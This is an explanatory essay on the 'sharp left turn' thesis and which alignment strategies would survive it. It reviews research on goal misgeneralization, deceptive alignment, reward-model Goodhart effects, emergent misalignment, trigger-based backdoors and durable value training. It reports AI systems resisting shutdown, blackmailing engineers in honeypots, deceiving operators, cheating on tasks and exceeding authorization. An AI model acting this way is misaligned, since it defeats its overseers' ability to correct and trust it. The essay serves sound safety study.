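# Which alignment strategies would survive if AI capabilities generalize further than alignment

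## The claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment

AI alignment research aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Most methods work through training. Developers reward behaviour they like, penalise behaviour they don't, and test whether the result holds up. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that these methods share a weakness. At some stage, they claimed, an AI system's abilities will carry over to situations far outside its training, but the good behaviour that training produced will not. Soares called this event the sharp left turn.

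Many researchers doubt that capabilities will generalize further than alignment. If that happened, much of current alignment work would stop helping just as AI systems became dangerous, and the practical question is which lines of research would still help.

### What training leaves in a system

Today's AI systems are neural networks, layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Training sets these weights automatically. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, the algorithm adjusts them when the network makes mistakes, to improve its performance. The standard method, gradient descent, measures the error, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it, makes all the changes, and repeats. Chatbot developers first train the network this way on an enormous body of text. Later they use reinforcement learning, which rewards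 good outputs and penalizes bad ones.

A trained network has skills and tendencies to use those skills for some things rather than others. Learned values are the goals, preferences and constraints that training leaves in a system. A filter on the system's outputs, or a computer with no internet connection, is an outside limit, not a learned value. The difference matters because an outside limit might still work after learned values have failed.

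Learned values can go wrong without anyone making an obvious mistake. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, an arcade game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. Once the agent was good at the game, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

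Moving the coin was a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets later. The agent kept its skills after the shift, but its goal, as far as one can infer a goal from behaviour, turned out to be "move right" rather than "get the coin". When a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, the failure is called goal misgeneralization. If the agent had fallen into the first pit after the coin was moved, that would have been an ordinary capability failure, which is usually less worrying because an incompetent system can't do much with a bad goal.

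*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the situation more generally. Two settings of a network's weights can both score well on the training data but behave differently on later data. Because the training score doesn't distinguish them, which one training reaches depends on the network's inductive biases and on chance, such as its random initial weights. The paper's definition of a goal is deliberately minimal. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the network contains anything like a desire or a representation of the goal.

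The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent only ever got points for coins. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels was enough to make the agent pursue it far more reliably. But this fix required someone to realise that moving right had always led to the coin in training, and to be able to watch the agent fail and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about systems for which nobody would notice such a correlation or be able to observe the failure and retrain.

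### Why the world corrects beliefs and not goals

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. One entry gives the central argument that capabilities generalize further than alignment. When a system has a false belief about the world, its predictions come out wrong ("reality hits back", in Yudkowsky's phrase), which gives gradient descent an error to reduce. A wrong goal that fits all the training cases produces no such error.

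In CoinRun, an agent that misjudges how far it can jump lands in a pit and loses the reward, and training changes the weights responsible. An agent that heads for the right-hand wall collects its 10 points every time during training, so gradient descent does not correct its goal.

Yudkowsky adds that questions about the environment have close to a single answer, so training on very different tasks pushes systems towards the same accurate picture of the world. But the question of what to aim at has many self-consistent answers. He also thinks general intelligence has a relatively simple core, which is why one kind of mind can both hunt and do physics, and that alignment has no similar core for gradient descent to find. He concludes: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

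Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), illustrates this by comparing good reasoning to a well with sloping sides. Many kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and a system that gets near enough to the edge slides in. Falling into the well doesn't determine what the system optimizes for, and no comparably strong well pulls its goals towards what people want.

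He then makes a stronger claim, that sliding into the well also tends to break the alignment a system already had. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so once a system reasons well about consequences, that reasoning works against any corrigibility its developers trained into it. Corrigibility is a disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for the system. Yudkowsky compares instilling it to getting a system that has mastered arithmetic to hold, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. Training might achieve this on a given set of problems, but he expects it to fail on new ones. One could accept the argument about free parameters and still reject the claim about broken alignment, which depends on the system weighing its trained habits against its other goals and concluding that the habits interfere.

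Soares illustrates the claim with a fictional team called OpenMind. Its systems learn, in games and simulated environments, to pursue an objective that the operators describe in English. They let designated characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral dilemmas correctly. The team decides that alignment was easy. Then one system starts to generalize far beyond its training. The team had also trained it to stop convincing itself that bad situations were unlikely, and this training carries over well because it is about having true beliefs. But the shutdown training stops working, and the system begins to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators where deception is useful.

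Deception may also start earlier, during training. A system has situational awareness if it knows that it is an AI and that people are training, testing or deploying it. Such a system could behave well in training because it expects this to serve other goals later, which is called deceptive alignment. Its good behaviour would then be very weak evidence of its values. Learned values could fail in several other ways, some of which involve no deception.

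Both men illustrate the general argument with human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism leaves behind through its own offspring and its relatives'. Our ancestors couldn't reason about fitness, but they evolved drives such as hunger and sexual desire, which served it well enough in the environment of the time. Their descendants can reason about fitness but haven't adopted it as their goal. They invented contraception and still enjoy rich food. Human abilities, meanwhile, generalized far enough to land people on the Moon, though our ancestors were never selected for rocket engineering.

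Yudkowsky also argues that human behaviour diverged from genetic fitness late, during one quick burst of technology, rather than when people took up farming. On his account, many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness failed at about the same time. Yudkowsky and Soares used the analogy again in their 2025 book, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. Critics dispute how much of it applies to gradient descent.

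Whether or not capabilities generalize further than alignment, researchers do not yet know in general when good behaviour extends beyond training. According to *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers understand little about how successive stages of training shape a model's final values, and most work on generalization in reinforcement learning has concerned capabilities instead. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) treat alignment as a problem in learning theory, asking whether a system that meets the requirements used in training will also meet requirements it has never encountered. They prove results about how much independent evaluation is needed to establish alignment across a stated collection of requirements, but they leave open the question of when learning will extend to unseen ones.

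### Three claims and two optional ones

*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) separates the predictions grouped under the term "sharp left turn" into three main claims and two optional ones.

The first claim is that capabilities will generalize far, meaning that a system will perform well in domains for which it was not trained. The danger depends on this, because nobody is going to train an AI specifically to disempower humanity. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that capabilities could generalize this far if a system does much of its learning outside gradient descent, much as human culture came to change faster than human genes. For example, a system might keep a growing memory or write documents for its own later use. Training might also produce a general method of learning that replaces a collection of narrow tricks.

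They next suppose that alignment techniques which worked on earlier systems will fail during this change. The mechanism just described gives one reason. If a system picks up new abilities from its own notes, a technique that exposes bad behaviour to gradient descent may have nothing to act on, or may work too slowly. Soares gives another reason in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022). He imagines scientists scanning animal brains throughout evolution and getting quite good at reading the visual cortex. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scientists' tools no longer show what it is thinking about.

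The scientists Soares describes have run into an ontology shift, a change in the concepts a system uses to describe the world. Such shifts cause problems for goals as well as for tools. Suppose an agent wants "the coin", by which it means a yellow disc on a screen. If it later comes to understand the game as numbers in a computer's memory, its old goal no longer determines what it should pursue.

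The remaining main claim is that people can't prevent the change or align the system while the change is happening. It may happen too fast for them to notice, or they may notice but be unable to make enough progress in time.

The two optional claims make the problem worse: that capabilities in all domains generalize at the same time, and that they do so in a discrete jump. A jump could occur if many skills had been improving steadily but all depended on a single missing one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest situational awareness as a possible missing skill, because a system that comes to understand its own place in the world can suddenly plan with everything else it knows.

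The question of which strategies hold up assumes that capabilities generalize far and that learned values fail to keep up. It doesn't need the optional claims. It concerns the transition, the period in which a system's capabilities begin to generalize far beyond its training, which may be sudden or gradual. A gradual transition gives people more time and probably more warning, but learned values can still fail during it. Nor does the question need the strongest reading of the claim about techniques, on which only methods of a wholly different kind would work. One of the four later added a similar qualification in a note on the post: deceptive alignment, for instance, could arise because existing tools happened to miss it, without those tools being fundamentally inadequate.

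Something like the claim about intervention has to be true by default, because nearly any strategy would work if people could always spot the failure and repair it. But several strategies work by making the claim false, so assuming that it holds under every strategy would rule them out before anyone had examined them.

The threshold here is the capability level above which people could no longer correct a failure of learned values. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he writes of the "first critical try". He grants that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but says that nobody can learn from the mistakes of a system strong enough to kill everyone. A pre-threshold system is useful for research but still below that level. How much such systems can help depends on where the transition starts. If it starts well below the threshold, researchers may see learned values fail in a system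 that they can still switch off, but they will not if a single jump carries a system across the threshold.

### Attacking the problem and routing around it

In his July essay, Soares asked whether each of about a dozen research proposals addressed this difficulty at all. He wrote most of his answers as imaginary dialogues and warned that he was probably misunderstanding the proposals in important ways, so his verdicts are better evidence of how he classifies plans than of what the plans contain.

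Soares thought many alignment proposals assumed that the hard part was already solved. One example is the proposal to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares asked how developers would make the systems truthful and keep them truthful through the sharp left turn. A developer who could keep a highly capable system aimed at truthfulness would already have solved the problem of keeping it aimed at a chosen goal.

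Among the rest, he distinguished plans that address the problem directly from plans that avoid it. His example of the first kind is John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions. Wentworth suspects that useful concepts have a common format, determined by the mathematics of the world rather than by the mind that uses them. If so, people could identify the concepts of even a very alien system and perhaps choose which of them it pursues. This research addresses systems that have already gone through the transition, including the shift in their ontology. Eric Drexler's proposal, which avoids the problem, is to divide AI into separate narrow services, none of which pursues its own goals in the wider world. People could then get through the dangerous period without ever using a system that has taken a sharp left turn.

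Soares expected neither plan to work. He doubted Wentworth's main hypothesis, and he thought someone else's undivided system would end the world before Drexler's services could save it. The distinction is about what a plan would accomplish if it worked as intended. He said it was good that some people were trying to route around the problem, but complained that the field had become a collection of contingency plans with hardly anyone working on a Plan A.

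Soares says a solution to this problem is "necessary but not sufficient". Someone who knew how to keep a system pointed in a chosen direction through the transition would still need to choose the direction, and he expects political and moral hurdles besides the technical ones. In the same essay, he calls sufficiently good global coordination a win condition, though one the world is nowhere near reaching. His claim that a solution is necessary therefore depends on his forecast that attempts to avoid the problem will fail, and a reader who thinks they are more likely to succeed than he does has no reason to accept it.

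### What it means for a strategy to survive

A strategy survives if it still lowers the risk when learned values fail in the transition, even if it doesn't remove the risk or attack the problem in Soares's sense. A working ban on systems above the threshold would survive, and so would a monitor that caught the failure early enough for people to act. A plan for giving a system better values would survive only if it supplied some reason why those values would hold where the values produced by ordinary training fail, or some way to repair them if they don't hold.

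Three questions bring out whether a given strategy does this:

- Does it act before the transition, during it, or by preventing it?
- What must still hold after capability has grown?
- Would anyone notice if it had failed?

How an alignment strategy could fail depends on when it acts. Work done before the transition has to last through it, and anything that operates during the transition has to keep pace with a changing system. Preventing the transition requires covering every developer who could build such a system, including those who never agreed to take part.

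Asking what must still hold for a strategy to work turns a general worry into a specific assumption, for which there may be evidence. The assumption might be that a concept keeps its meaning through an ontology shift, that a monitor can still read the system's reasoning, or that a government keeps enforcing a rule.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicts that systems will do better and better on measures of alignment before the transition, and that this will create a false sense of security. He admits that this is inconvenient for his position, since people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late. His prediction also makes his claim hard to test in advance, which is a fair reason to be less confident in it than he is. He says he could change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if systems passed significant capability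 thresholds with no sharp left turn.

OpenMind's shutdown training does badly on all three counts. The team did all of the work before the transition. The training would keep protecting people only if the trained habit outweighed whatever the system later worked out about the advantages of staying switched on. The team would keep seeing good test results until a system had both a reason to resist shutdown and the means to do it.

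## How trained values can fail as a system becomes more capable

OpenMind's shutdown training stopped working once a system could reason well about what shutdown would cost it. Learned values can also fail in other ways, and a strategy that deals with one may do nothing about another. It helps to separate five routes to failure:

- A proxy goal comes apart from the intended one.
- An ontology shift leaves the goal with no clear meaning.
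- New ability comes from the system's own learning, which doesn't teach values along the way.
- The system behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal (deceptive alignment).
- The system reflects on its goals and revises them.

The routes can combine. A system might pick up a proxy goal early in training, for instance, and hide it later.

### A proxy comes apart from the goal

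The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the right-hand wall had learned a proxy, something that coincided with the intended goal in every training level. Langosco and colleagues give two preconditions for this failure. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, since an agent that has only memorised a sequence of moves will fail at everything in a new level. Some proxy must also track the goal during training but not afterwards. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions. Whether the agent then learns the proxy depends on which is easier for the network to learn, the proxy or the goal. The proxy may be easier because it involves simpler features or comes up more often.

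Another of their games, Keys and Chests, shows an agent treating a means as an end. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so a key was always worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned it nothing.

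Even an agent said to have "ignored the coin" can often get it. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. An agent that moved right at random got it in 55.50%, presumably because the coin often lay in its path. The standard agent's small advantage could just come from dodging monsters and lava better.

More varied training helps, but how much depends on the task. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough to make an agent pursue coins anywhere. In a maze game that Langosco and colleagues built, the agent's target was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. Scattering the cheese around that corner made the agent better at finding it elsewhere, but the agent kept relying on location until the cheese was spread over quite a large region.

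All of these agents are small networks that play arcade games. They show that skills can carry over to a new situation when the intended goal does not, but not how often this would happen in a system above the threshold. Such a system would presumably understand that its developers had intended the coin to be the goal, but whether it would pursue that goal is an open question.

### More search for the same proxy

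In CoinRun the proxy failed because the situation changed. A proxy can also fail because a system gets better at pursuing it.

Suppose a system gives each option a score equal to its true value plus some error. Value and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system chooses the highest-scoring option it has examined, and a more capable system can examine more options.

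Value and error have the same spread, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The highest of 10 scores averages about 2.18, so the chosen option has an average true value of about 1.09. The highest of a million scores averages about 6.88, and the average true value rises to 3.44. Choosing directly by true value would give averages of 1.54 and 4.86. The error therefore lowers the true value of the chosen option, but searching more options still raises it.

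This changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, which means roughly that enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. About one error in a million then exceeds 1,000, while true values still follow the bell curve and hardly ever exceed 5. In a large enough set of options, the option with the biggest error therefore gets the top score, and its true value is roughly random.

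| Options searched | Average true value of the choice, normal error | Average true value of the choice, heavy-tailed error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.003 |

With ten options the heavy-tailed score is still worth consulting. With a million, the system might as well choose blindly.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their proofs concern a system that accepts any option whose score exceeds a bar. As the bar rises, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average for all options if the errors in the scores are heavy-tailed and the true values have sufficiently lighter tails. It instead grows without bound if the errors have tails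 lighter than any exponential curve and true value has no upper limit.

Chatbot developers already rely on a proxy of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, then train the chatbot to score highly on it. A penalty discourages the chatbot from moving far from its starting behaviour, where the reward model is most reliable. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty cannot guarantee more useful answers when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A chatbot could give its usual answers nearly all the time and occasionally produce an output with an extremely high score. The penalty would be tiny because the chatbot's behaviour would hardly have changed, yet its average reward could be arbitrarily high without its answers being any more useful.

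Kwa and colleagues tested which kind of error real reward models make by sampling scores from two open ones, using tens of thousands of random strings and chatbot outputs. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed. The theorems about raising the required score also assume that error and true value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues concede is probably false in practice. The evidence is even weaker for systems above the threshold, because they could come up with options quite unlike these samples, and nobody knows how large the errors would be there.

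### New concepts leave the goal undefined

After an ontology shift, a system may be able to restate its old goal in several ways that match on every case it has met but differ on later ones. It has to act on one of these or a mixture, and nothing in its training favoured any version.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, imagines a demigod called Ev who designed humans 100,000 years ago to have high genetic fitness and has now returned to see how they are doing. Suppose people later replace their DNA with an artificial molecule that can't get cancer. Ev's plan has failed if she wanted them to pass on DNA in particular, but not if she would accept any hereditary molecule that does the same job. She may never have thought about it, and either preference would have led her to design the same ancient humans.

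In CoinRun, everyone knew that the agent was supposed to get the coin. After an ontology shift, when a system's concepts change, developers may not know what they would have wanted, and more varied training can't cover a distinction that nobody has drawn yet. The most promising remedy is to find the system's concepts inside the network and track them through the shift.

Developers' concepts already differ from a network's in a milder way. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave. They trained open models on one value at a time, measured how much the others changed, and tried to predict these side effects. Predictions based on comparing written descriptions of the values had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured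 effects, where 1 would be perfect. Predictions based on comparing the models' internal activity as they applied the values reached 0.45. So two values with similar descriptions may be represented quite differently inside a network.

In the same experiments, though, different models grouped the values in much the same way, with an average correlation of 0.84. If that held for far more capable systems, their concepts might be less alien than this route requires. But the models had at most about 32 billion weights, and none went through an ontology shift.

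### Learning that doesn't teach values

While developers train a system, they can teach it values alongside each new skill. They lose this opportunity if the system starts to gain abilities by itself.

Byrnes explains how that could happen by considering a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in, though nobody has given them new data. On his account they are running a loop with three parts:

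1. They generate ideas, such as conjectures and possible proofs.
2. They select the ideas that hold up and discard the rest.
3. They add the surviving ideas to what they already know, and start the next round from there.

Without selection, the loop accumulates nonsense, and without the last step, each round starts from the same place as the one before. With all three parts, progress can continue indefinitely, which is how people got from stone tools to nuclear weapons with roughly the same brains.

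Byrnes thinks people underrate selection. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, could select good moves because a simulator determined who had won. Software that checks formal proofs plays a similar role in mathematics. But no simulator gives the right answer in economics, law or military strategy. People manage in these fields by using both experiment and what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is coherent. This sense can improve with practice even when there are no right answers to check against.

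Each round of the loop gives the system options it didn't have before, so the system keeps creating its own distribution shift. Its skills survive because feedback from the world keeps correcting its beliefs, but nothing similar corrects its goals. A disposition that developers instilled before the first round ends up governing choices that neither they nor the system could have imagined at the time. For this reason, the people in Byrnes's story would surprise Ev with video games and social media, even though she chose all their drives and tested them in the conditions of the day.

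Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge argue instead that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. As Byrnes summarises their case, it is usually easier to say what you want than to work out how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. A system that had absorbed such preferences could apply them to abilities it didn't yet have, and could ask a person when it was unsure. Byrnes accepts this for a system with a robust motivation to be helpful, but doubts that the motivation would stay robust as the loop kept changing the system's concepts and options. He also expects people to build systems that run the loop without anyone checking each step, because such checking limits what the system can do.

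In January 2025, Byrnes thought that the models publicly available then, which are now old, did not run the whole loop to any significant degree. They could judge ideas, but they didn't retain what they worked out in one conversation for the next. He guessed that the change would be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years.

### Good behaviour as a strategy

Deceptive alignment requires more of a system than the other routes do. The system must already have a goal its developers didn't intend, perhaps a proxy like the one in CoinRun. It must know that it is in training and care about what happens afterward. It must also work out that if it acts on its goal now, its developers will probably change the goal. It therefore does what they want, and the unintended goal survives training. Once the system judges that its developers can no longer change or stop it,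 it has no further reason to do what they want.

Greater capability makes several of these steps easier. A weak system with a bad goal might not detect that it is in training, or might detect this but be unable to plan around it. This is one way the late, abrupt failure that Soares predicts could happen, since the bad goal may have existed long before the behaviour changes.

A developer can still catch such a system with a test that it doesn't recognise as a test, but this gets harder as systems learn more about how people test them.

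### Revising goals on reflection

A system could also start with the values its developers intended and then change them. Training leaves a mixture of dispositions, some of which conflict. A system that examines its own motives may notice the conflicts and try to resolve them, and some ways of doing so discard a disposition the developers cared about. People do something similar. Byrnes points out that people who dislike the hunger or attention span evolution gave them now take drugs to change it.

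In a debate that Byrnes cites, Soares argued that a system able to make open-ended progress has to think about its own thinking, and that this leads it to rethink itself, which causes trouble. Byrnes isn't sure whether to believe this. He thinks it would depend on how the system works and how it acquired the ability, and he regards the step as "neither fine-by-default nor doomed".

Some revisions of a system's values may not be failures. Parents don't know what their grandchildren will value and mostly don't regard that as a catastrophe. Byrnes mentions the option of giving AI systems social and moral drives somewhat like people's, then endorsing whatever they come to want after learning and reflection. He calls this a "cop-out" and doesn't think it is what developers get by default. This approach would avoid the problem by no longer requiring the system to keep its original goals.

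### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on language models rarely isolate one of these routes, but several are relevant to them. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) using 6,000 programming requests. Every request was answered with code that had a security flaw, given without comment. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, doing so more than 80% of the time. It also started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, sometimes declaring that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 20%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

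Comparison models trained on secure code showed no such effect. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a class on security. The effect seems to depend on the intention that the examples suggest, rather than on the code. The affected model had apparently learned something about what sort of assistant it was.

Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization, because the harmful answers are scattered and don't serve any one goal. But it resembles the proxy route in that the training examples fit both a narrow lesson (write insecure code) and a broad one (be malicious), and the model didn't learn only the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to teach only a narrow lesson by varying how the training step size changed over time. They found no schedule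 that taught a model risky financial advice equally well with clearly less damage elsewhere. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the narrow examples, the more misaligned it became in general, though the damage was uneven across questions.

The effect also depends on capability. Betley and colleagues found almost none of it in weaker models, 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. The trend is worrying, but it covers a small range of models, and one can't extend it to systems above the threshold with any confidence. The increase may reflect how well a model picks up hints more than how well its values hold.

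The result most relevant to deceptive alignment is that fine-tuning could produce a model that was misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. Tests without the trigger would miss the misalignment. But the researchers had put the trigger there, so the model hadn't decided to hide anything, and most of the models in these experiments gave their malicious answers openly. Other researchers have looked inside the network for signs of emergent misalignment that may be visible before the misaligned behaviour is.

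### Values that carried over well

Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model with reinforcement learning, replacing 5% of the usual data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. A second model got the same amount of training on the usual data only. On 53 alignment evaluations built independently of the training data, the first model scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher than the second. It did better on 44 of them and significantly worse on 3.

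In another version of the experiment, the special 5% consisted entirely of conversations about health. The model still beat its counterpart on 17 of 19 evaluations, including several about deception and cheating on programming tasks. Health and programming have little in common on the surface, so the model had evidently learned something more general than how to behave in conversations about health. In CoinRun, by contrast, what the agent learned depended on a superficial feature of the training levels.

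The model refused more often than its counterpart, at 23.9% against 13.2% on the alignment evaluations and 2.7% against 1.5% in everyday conversations. This doesn't seem to fully explain its better results, because when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused, the advantage remained on 19 of 20 evaluations. They also considered whether the model had become better at recognising tests, which is the worry that deceptive alignment raises. The model did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used material from real users, though by a smaller margin of 3.6 points on average. They don't claim that this rules out test recognition as an explanation.

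Anthropic has reported similar successes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. The model gave in 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted only lowered the rate to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

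They then got the same improvement from a much smaller and quite different dataset, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model gave good advice. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a related Anthropic project, helps explain why documents might matter. Two models trained on different documents about their intended character could end up with different values after identical fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning data fits more than one goal, earlier training can help determine which one the model learns.

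These results are counterexamples to the idea that trained values never generalize beyond the training data. The values carried over between different kinds of conversation and task, all of which today's models can already handle. None of the models acquired new concepts or abilities through a loop of its own, so the results provide little evidence about failures that begin that way.

### Whether values last through later training

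Learning that a system does on its own is hard to study because current systems do so little of it. A rough substitute is to train values into a system first, then train it only on skills, and check how much of those values remains.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compares three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The versions differed in their midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training on general text and the later training that makes it useful. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well when they had an opportunity to misbehave, another was trained on 230,000 about AIs that chose badly, and the third skipped the stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

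On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked as expected, but the differences shrank as the tests became less similar to the documents. In conversation, the model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same on most evaluations, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one benchmark, the model trained on bad examples behaved better than the one trained on good examples, which OpenAI can't explain. When the models carried out tasks as agents using software tools, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

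Kutasov and colleagues, however, say that the gains from their documents persisted through reinforcement learning. The two findings don't contradict each other. OpenAI used an existing collection of fictional scenarios, while Anthropic wrote documents about the character it wanted a particular model to have. The models, later training and tests also differed. OpenAI says that other documents, or more of them, might have worked. Values instilled early sometimes last and sometimes don't, so nobody should assume they last without testing. This testing isn't always done. In an account of how automated researchers reduced alignment failures, for example, Anthropic says it didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

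Rewarding a model for breaking its rules is a harsher test. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first taught gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution with rules against causing harm and cheating on evaluations. Then they trained it to answer harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. They gave this second round of training to a copy that had never learned the constitution, too.

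Halfway through, the copy gave harmful answers to 82% of the rewritten requests, and the models with a constitution did so for 60%. By the end, the two rates were almost the same. In some runs, the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on other prompts, which slowed the change but didn't prevent it. Models also learned to cheat on programming tasks when cheating was rewarded, whether or not they had a constitution. A little of the earlier teaching survived, as the models with a constitution still cheated less on written tasks that differed from those used in training.

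Before giving a harmful answer, the models with a constitution argued 92% of the time that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The copy did this only 34% of the time. So the models still reasoned about their rules after the rules had stopped controlling their behaviour. Reward for harmful answers drove this change, and the argument may have been an excuse rather than a cause, so the change is only a bit like revising one's values on reflection. A system above the threshold might reconsider its values without such a reward.

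Khursheed and colleagues also found that giving reasons for the constitution's rules made little difference. That seems to conflict with the Anthropic result from Kutasov and colleagues, where reasons made a large difference. But Kutasov and colleagues tested whether good behaviour would extend to new situations, while Khursheed and colleagues tested whether it would withstand a reward for bad behaviour. The reasons in the Khursheed study were also rather odd, since the constitution derived its rule against harm from America's interest in leading AI.

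Jagadeesh and colleagues found more resistance in their model. After they fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a comparison model's score fell by 0.36. But the comparison model hadn't been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rewarding good traits from the effect of a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind.

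### Mixed evidence from successive models

The evidence so far is mixed on whether newer models behave worse, which one might expect if capabilities generally advanced faster than alignment. On Jagadeesh and colleagues' test of beneficial traits, OpenAI's models improved steadily from o3 through GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. But recent models remained relatively weak on some traits, including corrigibility, the trait that would matter most if other values failed.

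After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial honeypots, its blackmail rate was near zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those honeypots. Training on scenarios close to the test had improved the score more than the model's general behaviour. Later models did better after Anthropic changed its methods, so the problem could be corrected, at least while people could still find it and train again.

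In 2026, AI agents also exceeded their authorization in several cases. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that training which rewards rule-breaking may have contributed, though they don't establish this for any particular case. If they are right, these agents are closer to the CoinRun agent than to OpenMind's system, because they learned what their training rewarded instead of what their developers wanted.

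## Instilling goals or deference that the system itself preserves

Because trained values don't always last through later training, some researchers look for values that the system would have its own reasons to keep, even after the developers' techniques stop working. One candidate is a good goal, which a capable system would protect just as it would a bad one. Another is deference to people, which might still work despite small mistakes in training.

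### Why a system would protect its goal

A system whose goal is to collect coins can predict that it will collect fewer if training changes its goal to collecting keys. Whatever a system's goal is, it will probably achieve more of it by keeping that goal. Soares uses this kind of reasoning to explain why a capable system would resist correction. *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn*, a 2022 essay, argues that the same reasoning can help developers, because a system that already has the goals they intended would have reason to preserve them.

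The essay concedes that the transition would defeat most alignment techniques, including any that rely on human feedback and any inspection method that a deceptive system could fool. But it claims that a sufficiently safe goal instilled beforehand should persist, because a system able to interfere with its own training would stop the training from changing its goal. In deceptive alignment, a system protects a bad goal in the same way.

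The essay also reads the evolutionary analogy differently from Yudkowsky and Soares, who emphasise that people never adopted genetic fitness as a goal. It argues that people still value the things they did come to value, and try to protect them from future change. On this view the transition could even help, because developers would only have to get the goal right once if a system of roughly human ability took over preserving it. If gradient descent instead kept reshaping the goal all the way up to superintelligence, developers would have to keep it right at every level of capability.

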